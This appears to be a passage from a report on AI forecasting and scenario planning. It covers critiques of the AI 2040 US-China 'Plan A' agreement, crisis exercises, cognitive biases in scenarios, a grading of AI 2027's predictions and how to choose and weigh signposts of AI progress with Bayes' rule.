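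The authors also considered sabotaging foreign projects, using the American lead to work on safety, racing ahead, and shutting down AI development. They have some sympathy for a shutdown but doubt it would last. Arms-control agreements tend to weaken. Astral Codex Ten cites New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026. The authors therefore think the two countries should finish the work within a decade or two.

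According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Plan A's authors individually put the chance of it happening at 3 to 15 percent, and their analysis gives the agreement a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, the estimates for Plan A or something like it ranged from 5 to 20 percent, and Kokotajlo saw roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopted it.

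### What if the agreement breaks down?

If the deal collapsed, the world could be worse off than before it, because computing power would have kept growing in the meantime. The proposed remedy is "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, so each can destroy the other's data centres without attacking its homeland. The chips also stop working unless the rival keeps sending them permission to run. If one side cheats, the other destroys its new computers, and both return to roughly where they were before the deal.

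Tom Davidson examines this arrangement in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. The danger is an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI at an accelerating pace. By Davidson's reading of the scenario, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The paper estimates that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. After two tenfold increases, an explosion in 2033 would run about 25 times faster than in 2030. After four, an explosion in 2040 would run about 600 times faster. A process that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

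One reader on the forum LessWrong objected that nobody could compress a year into a day, because some experiments take a week however many computers are available. That is a good reason to reject the figure for 2040, but the problem remains without that figure. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, a follow-up post by one of the authors, gives a range of 3.5 to 8 for the effect of a tenfold change in computing power. Even at 3.5, an explosion in 2033 would run about twelve times faster and finish in a month.

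Davidson also doubts that either country would carry out the threat. If the United States cheats, China can destroy the American data centres and lose its own in return, or leave them alone and join the race. Fear of retaliation stops nuclear powers from firing first, but here it would stop China from punishing the United States. Carrying out the threat would also mean destroying the other country's chip factories and robots, which by then make up most of the economy, and Davidson thinks neither country would be likely to do that.

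Davidson would begin the other way round, freezing the supply of computing power and letting algorithms improve slowly. Governments could allow more computers later if that proved safer, but they would find it very hard to destroy valuable data centres that already existed. The drawback is that secret projects can steal algorithms more easily than chips. Davidson is unsure which approach is safer and is broadly sympathetic to Plan A. The authors knew of the problem from a draft review, and the follow-up post suggests writing a full scenario for a version that limits computers instead of algorithms.

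Davidson's criticism is especially useful because it accepts most of the storyline's premises and uses its numbers. Davidson could make these calculations only because the storyline gives dates, quantities and locations, which a general proposal for "international cooperation on AI" would not have included.

### Other objections and the authors' replies

Many critics reject the political assumptions in *AI 2040*. Friedman argues that Plan A attracts China by offering access to American research and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would be least willing to make. Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. *AI 2040* also assumes that an American president can quickly direct private laboratories, although Congress, the courts and the states all have a say. Friedman would start with smaller steps, such as crisis hotlines and limited inspections.

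The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* questions whether China would feel it was losing, given its lead in batteries, robots, electricity and much else. One of the authors replied that the side that is behind has more reason to want an agreement, so the United States might become keener if China caught up. That would not solve the problem, because the plan needs both countries to want the deal at the same time.

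The same critic also points out that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. In the story, a Chinese company finds a promising way in 2031 for AI to keep learning while it works. American regulators want to ban the technique, but Chinese regulators disagree. The president calls Xi Jinping, they argue and threaten each other, and Xi gives way. The critic doubts that governments would put their economies at a rival's mercy without agreeing how to settle such disputes. The author replied that the team had discussed adding more structure, that even this loose arrangement would be better than the present one, and that they would welcome a better design. They may be right that it would be an improvement, but their story gives no reason to expect that such disputes would usually end well.

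The plan also raises privacy concerns, because inspectors could read most of what passes through the monitored data centres, and in the story nearly everything in the economy does. Services that guarantee to keep no record of users' requests may use computing power equivalent to only 100,000 H100s worldwide, AI chips that Nvidia introduced in 2022. The limit for services without that guarantee is 100 billion, so the guaranteed share is about a millionth of the total. The author replied that surveillance would be worse under the alternatives, except perhaps a shutdown, and that Plan A could work with a much larger private share.

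Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objects to the storyline format. Krier argues that it is easy to build a story that favours a chosen outcome, and that the detail makes prediction and recommendation hard to tell apart. Krier also thinks that a step-by-step plan leaves too little room for trial and error. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies that writing a consistent story was difficult and often meant giving up favoured ideas. It maintains that ten extra years would allow far more trial and error than a race. It concedes that Plan A could have separated hopes from predictions more clearly, and calls this a weakness of the format.

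The two sides mean different things by "trial and error". Plan A gives researchers time to experiment with AI, but it commits governments early to an enormous system of inspection and foreign data centres. One reader of Astral Codex Ten asked how the plan would change if AI stopped speeding up its own development, and an adaptive plan would have to cover that case.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee rejects the premise that superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful, and therefore finds the scenario so implausible that he hardly knows where to begin. By contrast, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, expects people working with AI on alignment to reach wrong answers, and prefers a shutdown. Zvi, who reports both views, thinks anyone who doesn't expect superintelligence soon should oppose Plan A.

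Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is unsure which camp is right and suggests that the two camps agree on triggers in advance. For example, they could agree that both would become more open to a slowdown if unemployment passed 25 percent within a set period. Each camp could accept this because it expects events to prove it right. Zvi likes the idea but doubts that anyone would keep the agreement, since people have crossed earlier red lines without slowing down.

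### Crisis exercises

In a storyline, the author decides what everybody does. In a crisis exercise, the organisers set the opening and the participants make the decisions, so they can act in ways the organisers did not plan. The AI Futures Project values its tabletop exercise because each player looks after the interests of one role.

Each exercise in RAND's Day After AGI series presents an acute crisis for American security that is also a signpost on a path to a world transformed by AI. In a meeting led by a simulated national security adviser, participants work out what the crisis means, discuss options that their staffs present, and recommend a response to the president. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one exercise, "Two Moonshots", which has two turns. In the first turn, intelligence agencies report that China will spend $200 billion to reach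 AGI within twelve months. In the second, a leading American company announces that it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI, and asks for government support.

Participants could not easily tell whether either claim was true, and they wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly. Many favoured investing more, loosening energy rules and giving AI companies access to sensitive government data. They disagreed about whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who thought it would, and who feared China more than AI itself, recommended speeding up American development or acting against the Chinese programme. Some of these measures would have bypassed normal government procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with China.

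In the exercise, the same news led to opposite recommendations, depending on what people already believed about AGI. A dramatic announcement is therefore likely to start a new argument, even if officials hope it will settle the current one. The exercise also suggests that having someone who can test a company's claim is a robust action, since every group needed such a person.

Intelligence Rising is a longer-running game in which teams play governments and AI companies as the technology advances. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) described an early version they had tested at more than 30 events, with 3 to 70 participants. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) drew on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. In those games, races between teams were often destabilising.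 Players repeatedly reached international agreements but struggled to maintain them. Cyberattacks and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

These findings fit the worries about Plan A, but they are weak evidence about real governments. The designers decide how quickly AI improves, what players may do and how likely a cyberattack is to succeed, so a race that recurs in 43 games may partly reflect the rules. The games also share the same designers and many assumptions, so they are not 43 independent tests. Facilitators' impressions can help find patterns but can't establish how often those patterns would occur outside the game.

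Players also aren't under the same pressures as the people they represent. They don't lose an election or a fortune if they choose badly, they decide in hours, and they can sign a treaty without persuading a legislature. A reader of the AI Futures Project's proposal argued that real leaders sometimes act out of pride or on a whim, so a player who calmly pursues a country's interests may be a poor guide to them. A game of Plan A might well reveal that nobody knows how long it would take to confirm that the other side had cheated, or who has the authority to order the destruction of a data centre, but it couldn't show whether a real president would give that order.

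## Do scenarios improve judgement, and how have AI scenarios fared?

A detailed storyline exposed the clash of dates in the labour ministry's plan, but detail can also mislead. Each added event makes a story less likely to come true, but often makes it seem more likely to readers. Psychologists have studied this effect since the early 1980s. They know much less about whether scenario planning improves decisions, and AI scenarios have only recently become old enough to check against events.

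### How detail distorts probabilities

In July 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would suspend relations. Both events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, but the second group's average estimate was 0.47 percent and the first group's was 0.14 percent. The invasion apparently made the suspension easier to believe by providing a reason for it.

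In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. Putting the two versions side by side doesn't reliably prevent it. They described a woman with a history of political activism to 142 students, and 85 percent thought she was more likely to be both a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, describes adding detail to scenarios as a trade-off in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He acknowledges that vague statements are more likely to be true, but says that working through events in detail produces specific hypotheses, which can be valuable even if each is unlikely.

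Considering several futures instead of just one can still distort judgement. In experiments reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock asked experts to judge how likely various futures were for countries such as Canada, where Quebec might have seceded, and then to work through detailed scenarios of how each future could come about. The probabilities of futures that exclude one another and cover every possibility must add up to one, but after the exercise the experts' probabilities added up to more than one. The open-minded experts, who were otherwise the better forecasters, were the most affected, probably because they found it easy to imagine each story coming true.

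The labour ministry could make the same mistake. Suppose its officials begin with a 30 percent chance of fast adoption and a 70 percent chance of slow adoption. They then describe three routes to each, and put the fast routes at 20, 15 and 15 percent and the slow ones at 30, 25 and 25. These add up to 130 percent. Dividing every figure by 1.3 brings the total back to 100, but the chance of fast adoption has risen from 30 to 38 percent, although nobody has learned anything new about AI. The ministry would do better to ask for probabilities before the exercise and to make officials give reasons for any later change.

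### What scenario exercises improve

Few experiments have tested the benefits of scenario planning. Phadnis (2017) searched the literature and found only three that tested whether it influences managers' judgement, all of them with students. Two measured confidence and came to opposite conclusions.

The third and best known, Meissner and Wulf's *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (2013), tested 252 graduate management students for framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts appear as a gain or as a loss. A minister with this bias might approve a programme described as keeping 60 percent of displaced workers in employment but reject the same programme described as leaving 40 percent without a job. Scenario planning reduced the bias. It also improved the quality of decisions more than traditional planning tools did, but as Phadnis points out, the students rated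 that quality themselves. They had just spent hours on the exercise, which may well have inclined them to think it helped.

*How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* compared executives' strategic choices before and after a scenario workshop. Their confidence didn't change, but their choices often changed dramatically, usually towards more flexible options and long-term value. Planners hope for flexibility under deep uncertainty, but it costs money, and the study couldn't show whether the new choices turned out better.

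*Overcoming strategic persistence* came closer to measuring results, using a business game in which players had to abandon a strategy that had stopped working. Those who had imagined several futures found it easier to switch, though the effect depended on how well they had done before. Switching was correct by design in the game, whereas a real manager may be right to wait. Phadnis mentions a field study that links scenario planning to faster company growth, but it can't rule out the possibility that well-run companies are more likely to use the method.

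None of these studies shows that scenarios make forecasts more accurate. They measured confidence, bias, willingness to change course and people's ratings of their own decisions. In *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues (2022) called the need for evidence pressing and argued for more experiments. In a reply to critics a year later, Derbyshire and colleagues said they had run three controlled experiments of their own and that the results were still under review.

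On this evidence, the ministry can reasonably use scenarios to find weak points and to make officials more ready to change the retraining plan, but it has no good reason to trust the officials' probability estimates more after the workshop than before.

### Checking AI 2027 against events

*AI 2027* is easier to grade than most scenarios because it contains many dated predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), published in February 2026, compared the predictions for 2025 with what had happened. It gave each measure a pace, where 1 means that events moved as fast as predicted and 0.5 means half as fast. It found that, overall, events had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace.

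| Measure | Prediction in *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark | 85 percent by mid-2025 | 74.5 percent |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The benchmark forecast was far off. The score started at 72 percent and rose 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. The authors also found that AI was speeding up AI research less than they had predicted, mainly because they had overestimated the speed-up at the start of the scenario. By their revised estimate, AI helped about as much at the end of 2025 as they had originally thought it did in early 2025.

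The predictions were more accurate about the general picture. As predicted, AI agents for everyday errands arrived but struggled to find users, while coding agents became popular with professionals and needed less and less supervision. Some of these predictions were easy, and the authors admit that their account of how companies train models was already true when they published it.

The 65 percent figure is an average across categories of prediction. If every prediction counts equally, the average is 75 percent and the median 84, but seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, so that topic gets almost half the weight. The time horizon prediction can count as a hit or a miss, depending on which curve is used. The time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of the authors' central trajectory, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error.

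*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside assessment, was more favourable. It found that everything the scenario had predicted for August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September, about a month late, but acknowledged that these were the easiest predictions to verify.

In the story, AI advances from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65 percent of that speed, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved the estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly. Dividing by 0.65 assumes that the story is right about everything except its speed, an assumption that critics dispute. A year of fairly good predictions about coding agents is weak evidence that automated research would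 lead to superintelligence within months.

In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note raising their estimate of the pace to about 75 percent. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) published a new assessment, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, which put it between 70 and 90 percent. They had dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the new figure doesn't measure quite the same thing as the old one.

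The story's political predictions had been less accurate. In its section on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and prioritises acquiring computing power, but the authors saw no sign that this had happened. They thought the story was about right on the gap between Chinese and American models. The leading companies were also less secure than the fictional OpenBrain. The authors' biggest error was in predicting how important the public would consider AI, though they suspect that they chose a poor survey to measure it.

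### How the authors' dates have moved

The forecasts behind the story have moved back and forth. The table gives the dates by which Kokotajlo and Lifland saw a 50 percent chance of AGI. The dates come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), except for the approximate ones in the last row, which come from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

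| When they gave the date | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 (Kokotajlo), 2021 (Lifland) | 2070 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* appeared | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) later added a note explaining that, at publication, 2027 was the *modal* year, the single most likely one, and not the median. Suppose a forecaster gives 2026 a 10 percent chance, 2027 20 percent, 2028 15 percent and 2029 10 percent. The most likely year is 2027, but the running total doesn't pass 50 percent until 2029. Several newspapers compared the old modal year with newer medians, and so overstated how much later the forecasts had become. Readers could easily have made the same mistake, since the title gives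 a year and the medians were not prominent.

The dates moved later during 2025, partly because the authors corrected their model and partly because progress seemed slower than in the story. They moved earlier again in April 2026, after new models had extended the trend in time horizons and coding agents had become much more useful.

The largest change came in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI itself caused most of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up below 4 percent. They now expected AI to outperform the best human research teams in 2027 unless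 somebody deliberately slowed development. They put the chance of AI beating top experts at virtually every cognitive task before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent.

In August, AI's contribution to research was one of the measures furthest behind the scenario, but three months later it was ahead. Either research accelerated very suddenly or nobody has been measuring AI's contribution well, and the second explanation seems at least partly true.

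Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but thinks that people have changed their minds too quickly. The main objection in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) is that faster AI research doesn't show that AI will soon be superhuman at everything else. Other fields may need data that is slow to collect, as sceptics were already arguing before METR's report. Tadepalli also suspects that Anthropic gave its researchers more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration. Tadepalli had earlier used a calculation of AI's contribution that assumed AI made each researcher seven times faster. If that were true, the company should prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers to losing its best models. OpenAI's researchers, asked a similar question, gave answers that imply a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

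The objection about other fields matters most to the labour ministry, because insurance clerks don't do AI research. The ministry should also be cautious because the forecast dates have changed, and a plan with a two-year lead time can't be rebuilt around each new estimate. An official who followed Kokotajlo's median would have been planning in January for the end of 2030, and by November for a much earlier date.

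### Other forecasts

The forecasts in *AI 2027* were somewhat too fast, but most others from the period were too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. The public and the superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it most. AI experts did better but were also too slow. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. According to Todd, anyone who expected what these leaders predicted for six months ahead to happen in six to 18 months would have done well. In March 2025, Todd published forecasts for the end of 2026 that extended existing trends, and these were also too slow.

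Whether forecasters overestimated or underestimated AI progress also depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88 percent by the end of 2025. The best model reached 81 percent. The same respondents underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half.

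Kokotajlo had already written a scenario in 2021 for the years up to 2026. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander writes that a reader who didn't know its publication date could mistake it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years. Alexander helped write the sequel, so he is not an independent judge, but the scenario does predate ChatGPT.

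Another well-known text, Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, predicted in 2024 that AGI would arrive by 2027. In June 2026, *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rated three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as still open and two as too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that open-source models would fade, and much of the essay's argument about geopolitics relied on it.

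These records all cover a short period, and the predictions within each one tend to succeed or fail together. If AI progress is faster than expected, benchmarks, revenue and time horizons will probably all beat their forecasts, so 15 correct predictions don't amount to 15 separate successes. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, because without enough of them nobody can check whether events that a forecaster calls 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time.

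### The British set and the slow futures

The British government's scenarios carry no probabilities, so they can't be right or wrong in the same way, but they can still fail by leaving out what happens. By that standard the low end of the 2023 set was soon out of date, since by 2026 leading systems were planning and carrying out long tasks on their own. The Government Office for Science cites METR's estimate that the time horizon at a 50 percent success rate rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a doubling about every three months.

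The office also had to account for events that had changed the political background. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheaply trained rival to Western systems in January 2025, China went on to lead in open-weight models, and American policy turned from safety towards growth. The office rewrote all the scenarios and the evidence behind them but kept the list of critical uncertainties nearly unchanged. So the experts of 2023 had asked good questions but set one of the limits too low. Slow publication didn't help, since the scenarios appeared in April 2025 and their replacements 14 months later.

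The slow scenarios in the 2026 sets also already seem to underestimate progress. In the OECD's stalled scenario, AI can complete four-hour software tasks, but the best models had already passed that level when the paper appeared. METR's estimate from the same month was 12 hours. The two-day tasks in the OECD's scenario of slowing progress are only two doublings beyond that.

AI can now do much longer tasks if the results are easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the time horizon on such software tasks is about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, when its author had expected only four times. But on tasks picked at random inside AI companies, the horizon is only a half to a third as long as on METR's. To replace an employee, a company needs AI that can do those tasks too.

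Early test results may be a more specific problem for Britain's Slow Burn scenario, in which progress slows after 2028 and AI in 2030 is still limited at producing new insights. Producing them depends partly on research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. Lifland and colleagues mention that in preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which is testing this skill, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks with checkable answers.

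The Government Office for Science could reply that tasks with checkable answers are a special case. In Slow Burn, AI can outperform experts in fields where results are easy to verify, such as software engineering and cybersecurity. People remain better at strategy, negotiation and open-ended work, which tasks with checkable answers can't measure well. Even so, the result came four years before the date the scenario describes, and it is a reason to doubt the scenario's general statement about new insights.

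A slowdown could still happen, but it would start from a higher level than either set of scenarios assumes. If the OECD's stall meant one more doubling from 12 hours, AI would stop at 24 hours instead of four. The labour ministry should keep a slow future in its plans, but define it as a slowdown from the latest measured level and revise that level at least once a year. It should also keep the low adoption of Slow Burn, because a more capable model doesn't by itself make a hospital or an insurer reorganise its work faster.

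### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can come true partly because people believe it. The standard example is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip company Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and predicted that the doubling would continue for another ten years. In 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years. From the 1990s the industry published roadmaps that turned the trend into dated targets for each part of the manufacturing process.

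The roadmaps helped because no company could make the next generation of chips alone. A firm that built machines for printing circuits had to know when chipmakers would want finer lines, and chipmakers had to know when the machines would be ready. A firm that was late would lose customers, and one that was early would have spent money on equipment nobody could use yet, so it made sense to aim for the date in the roadmap. As long as most firms did so, the forecast stayed roughly accurate. The long success of Moore's law is therefore poor evidence that Moore could foresee the technology. Physical limits and rising costs eventually slowed progress in the 2010s, and the international roadmap in its old form ended in 2016.

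Forecasts of AI can help bring about what they predict. If investors, chipmakers and power companies all expect AI to do most research by 2028, they may build the data centres that make it possible. A government that expects its rival to get there first may remove obstacles to AI development at home. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that they aimed for accuracy in *AI 2027*, but readers can still treat a prediction as a target.

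A warning can also prevent what it predicts. In November, Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause, or at least a much slower pace, because they expected AI to overtake human researchers in 2027. If companies take the advice and AI does not overtake researchers that year, critics may call the forecast a false alarm, and nobody will be able to check what would have happened without the pause. The group had partly prepared for this in August by specifying that its dates assume development as fast as is technically feasible. That is the right forecast for someone deciding whether to slow down, but it also makes the group harder to prove wrong, since almost any regulation or boycott could excuse a missed date.

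Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts, which estimate what would happen under different policies. Suppose the labour ministry's adviser estimates a 30 percent chance that office unemployment passes 7 percent if the government does nothing, and a 15 percent chance if it subsidises employers who keep their staff. The minister can see what the subsidy might achieve, and critics can later grade only the forecast for the policy the government chose.

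## What makes an observation a useful signpost?

An observation is a useful signpost if it is much more likely in one future than in another. Suppose a labour ministry wants to know whether firms will adopt AI quickly or slowly. It would learn very little from a new record score on a famous benchmark, because AI companies would probably set new records in either future. It would learn more if a large insurer handed most of its claims work to AI and still hadn't rehired anyone a year later. That could also happen if adoption is slow, but it is much less likely.

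### How far an event should change an estimate

Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, gives the size of the change. For two futures it is:

P(fast | event) = P(fast) × P(event | fast) ÷ [P(fast) × P(event | fast) + P(slow) × P(event | slow)]

Here P(event | fast) means the chance of the event if adoption is fast. Suppose the ministry starts with a 30 percent chance of fast adoption and 70 percent of slow. It thinks the insurer will switch within two years with probability 0.8 if adoption is fast and 0.2 if it is slow. Multiplying gives 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for fast and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for slow. The total is 0.38, and 0.24 is about 63 percent of that. So if the insurer switches, the ministry should raise its estimate of fast adoption from 30 to about 63 percent. If the probabilities for the benchmark record are 0.9 and 0.8, the same calculation raises the estimate to only about 33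 percent.

The difference comes from the ratio of the two probabilities, which is 4 for the insurer and about 1.1 for the benchmark. After the insurer's switch, an official who began at 10 percent would move to 31 percent, and one who began at 50 percent would move to 80 percent. They would still disagree, but both would have raised their estimates substantially.

The ministry also learns when a signpost fails to appear. If two years pass without the insurer's switch, the estimate should fall to about 10 percent. If they pass without a new benchmark record instead, it should fall to 18 percent, so for this signpost the absence of a record is more informative than a record. Every signpost therefore needs a deadline, because without one people can wait indefinitely and never count its absence as evidence.

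The two probabilities are judgements, and people who disagree about AI will often disagree about them too. A sceptic might think that insurers follow fashions, and give the switch a probability of 0.5 in the fast future and 0.4 in the slow one. Seeing the switch should then raise the sceptic's probability of the fast future from 30 percent to only 35. It helps to write the numbers down in advance, because afterwards everyone can say that they expected the event all along. If an event happens that seemed very unlikely in both futures, the ministry should suspect that it has left out a third future.

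### Signposts that overlap

Suppose a second insurer makes the same switch a month later. If the ministry treats this as independent evidence, again with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, its estimate rises from 63 to 87 percent. But the two insurers may have bought the same software from the same supplier. In that case, once the first has switched, the second may be very likely to follow in either future, say with a probability of 0.95 if adoption is fast and 0.9 if it is slow. The estimate should then rise only to 64 percent.

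Signposts for AI overlap a great deal, as the predictions in *AI 2027* did. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so they may make the same mistakes. The researchers still recommend combining several imperfect measures rather than trusting one. Combining measures works best when they can go wrong for different reasons, as payroll records and software tests can.

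Analysts can avoid double counting by asking how likely the second event is in each future *once the first has happened*. This soon becomes laborious, because four yes-or-no signposts have 16 possible combinations and ten have 1,024. That is a good reason to keep the list short.

### Early, measurable, hard to game and relevant

Even a strong signpost is no help if it appears too late to give people the time they need to respond. A collapse in wage-tax revenue, for example, would be excellent evidence of fast AI adoption, but it would come so late that it would be almost useless as a warning. Scoring methods can also delay a warning. Sarma and colleagues cite research arguing that some apparently sudden jumps in AI ability resulted from all-or-nothing scoring, and that finer scoring showed steady improvement.

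The ministry must also be able to measure the signpost, and asking people is often not enough. In a 2025 randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them 20 percent faster, but the tools had made them 19 percent slower. A survey of those programmers would have wrongly shown a speedup.

A measure tends to lose its value when somebody's income or reputation depends on it. MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, appeared in 2020, when the best-known model scored about 43 percent and human experts about 90. GPT-4 scored 86 percent by 2023, and the leading models were soon all scoring in the high 80s. Part of the rise may have come from models seeing the questions in training. When researchers hid one of the answer options, GPT-4 guessed the missing text 57 percent of the time. Sarma and colleagues also describe how the model Meta entered on a public leaderboard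 was specially tuned and differed substantially from the version it released. Similarly, if the ministry taxed firms for each worker they replaced with AI, firms would soon give other reasons for dismissals, though total employment in each occupation would be harder to disguise.

The last test is whether the signpost could change a decision. If the ministry will build the payment system anyway, it should focus on signposts for choices that are still open, such as when to start paying. Other departments will need different signposts. Sarma and colleagues argue that security officials should watch what AI can do in tests before release, since a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. A labour ministry cares more about how firms use AI.

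### Where signposts come from

Using the assumption-based method of Dewar and colleagues, the ministry would look for a sign that its retraining plan is failing, such as a fall in the share of graduates who have a job six months after the course. Such a signpost is almost certain to be relevant, but it may come late. It also may not show which future is arriving, because graduates can fail to find work in an ordinary recession too. Planners can also miss an assumption they have never thought to question.

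Sarma and colleagues start from what experts disagree about, and look for observations that would change somebody's mind. Their indicators include the following:

| What to watch | Disputed question |
|---|---|
| Reasoning on tasks that models can't solve from memory | Can present methods reach general intelligence? |
| Share of AI research and engineering done by AI; AI's contribution to new research directions | Will AI greatly speed up its own development? |
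| Productivity of workers at different skill levels; use beyond first trials; national productivity figures | How quickly will capable AI change the economy? |
| Cost of training runs, and whether extra computing power still makes models more capable | Are the returns from scale diminishing? |
| Tests of skills relevant to cyberattacks, biological weapons and autonomous operations | Are models moving from knowledge to dangerous action? |

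The table has no probabilities, so a reader can't work out how much a given change should count. But the discussion behind it carefully considers which observations would help show whether present methods are sufficient. People who think they are and people who doubt it both expect benchmark scores to keep rising, so higher scores alone don't show who is right. Sarma and colleagues would instead check whether models from training runs costing $10 billion or more can handle problems unlike any in their training data.

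The other two big disputes are harder. If AI does a growing share of AI research, development may be about to accelerate, or the extra help may be just enough to maintain the present pace. The ratio of probabilities may therefore be close to 1 unless somebody also measures the pace of progress, and the best data on that are inside the companies. The other dispute is about economic change. Millions of people have taken up AI quickly, while national productivity figures have shown little effect. That fits both a future of slow adoption and the early years of a major transformation, because firms often have to reorganise before a new technology pays off, which took decades with electricity. Sarma and colleagues concede that evidence may not settle this dispute gradually. The labour ministry cares about this dispute most, so it needs narrower signposts than "productivity", such as the share of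 insurance claims that no person handles.

A third method works backwards from a future ability. In *Artificial Canaries* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone named their early warning signs after the birds that miners used to detect poisonous gas. Experts list milestones on the way to, say, human-level AI, and draw arrows from each milestone to those it makes possible. A milestone with many outgoing arrows is a good candidate for a canary, because progress there could open several routes at once. For the ministry, a canary might be AI that learns a firm's procedures on the job, which would affect claims, payroll and purchasing together. The method depends on the experts' diagram, so there may be no warning if AI reaches the goal by a route nobody drew.

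### Conditional trees

None of these methods measures how good a signpost is. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) at the Forecasting Research Institute tried to do so in *Conditional Trees*, a study of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Participants first estimated the chance of extinction, then named events, usually at successive dates, that had at least a 10 percent chance of happening and would change their estimate considerably. The events form a tree that splits into "yes" and "no" branches at each event, and each branch has its own probability of extinction. The team turned the suggestions into 75 precisely worded questions.

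The researchers rated questions by their *value of information*, which is how much the answer can be expected to change a forecaster's estimate, allowing for how likely each answer is. In a simple version of this measure, the ministry takes the average change in percentage points. The insurer's switch has a 38 percent chance overall and would raise the estimate by 33 points, while its absence would lower it by 20, so the average change is about 25 points. For the benchmark record it is about 4. (McCaslin and colleagues used a more complicated formula with the same purpose.)

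A dramatic event can be a poor signpost because it is so unlikely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives experts' median estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2030. They are 1 percent if progress is rapid and 0.08 percent if it is slow. The catastrophe is therefore more than 12 times as likely under rapid progress, but for someone who starts with a 30 percent probability of rapid progress, learning whether it happened would change that probability by less than half a percentage point on average.

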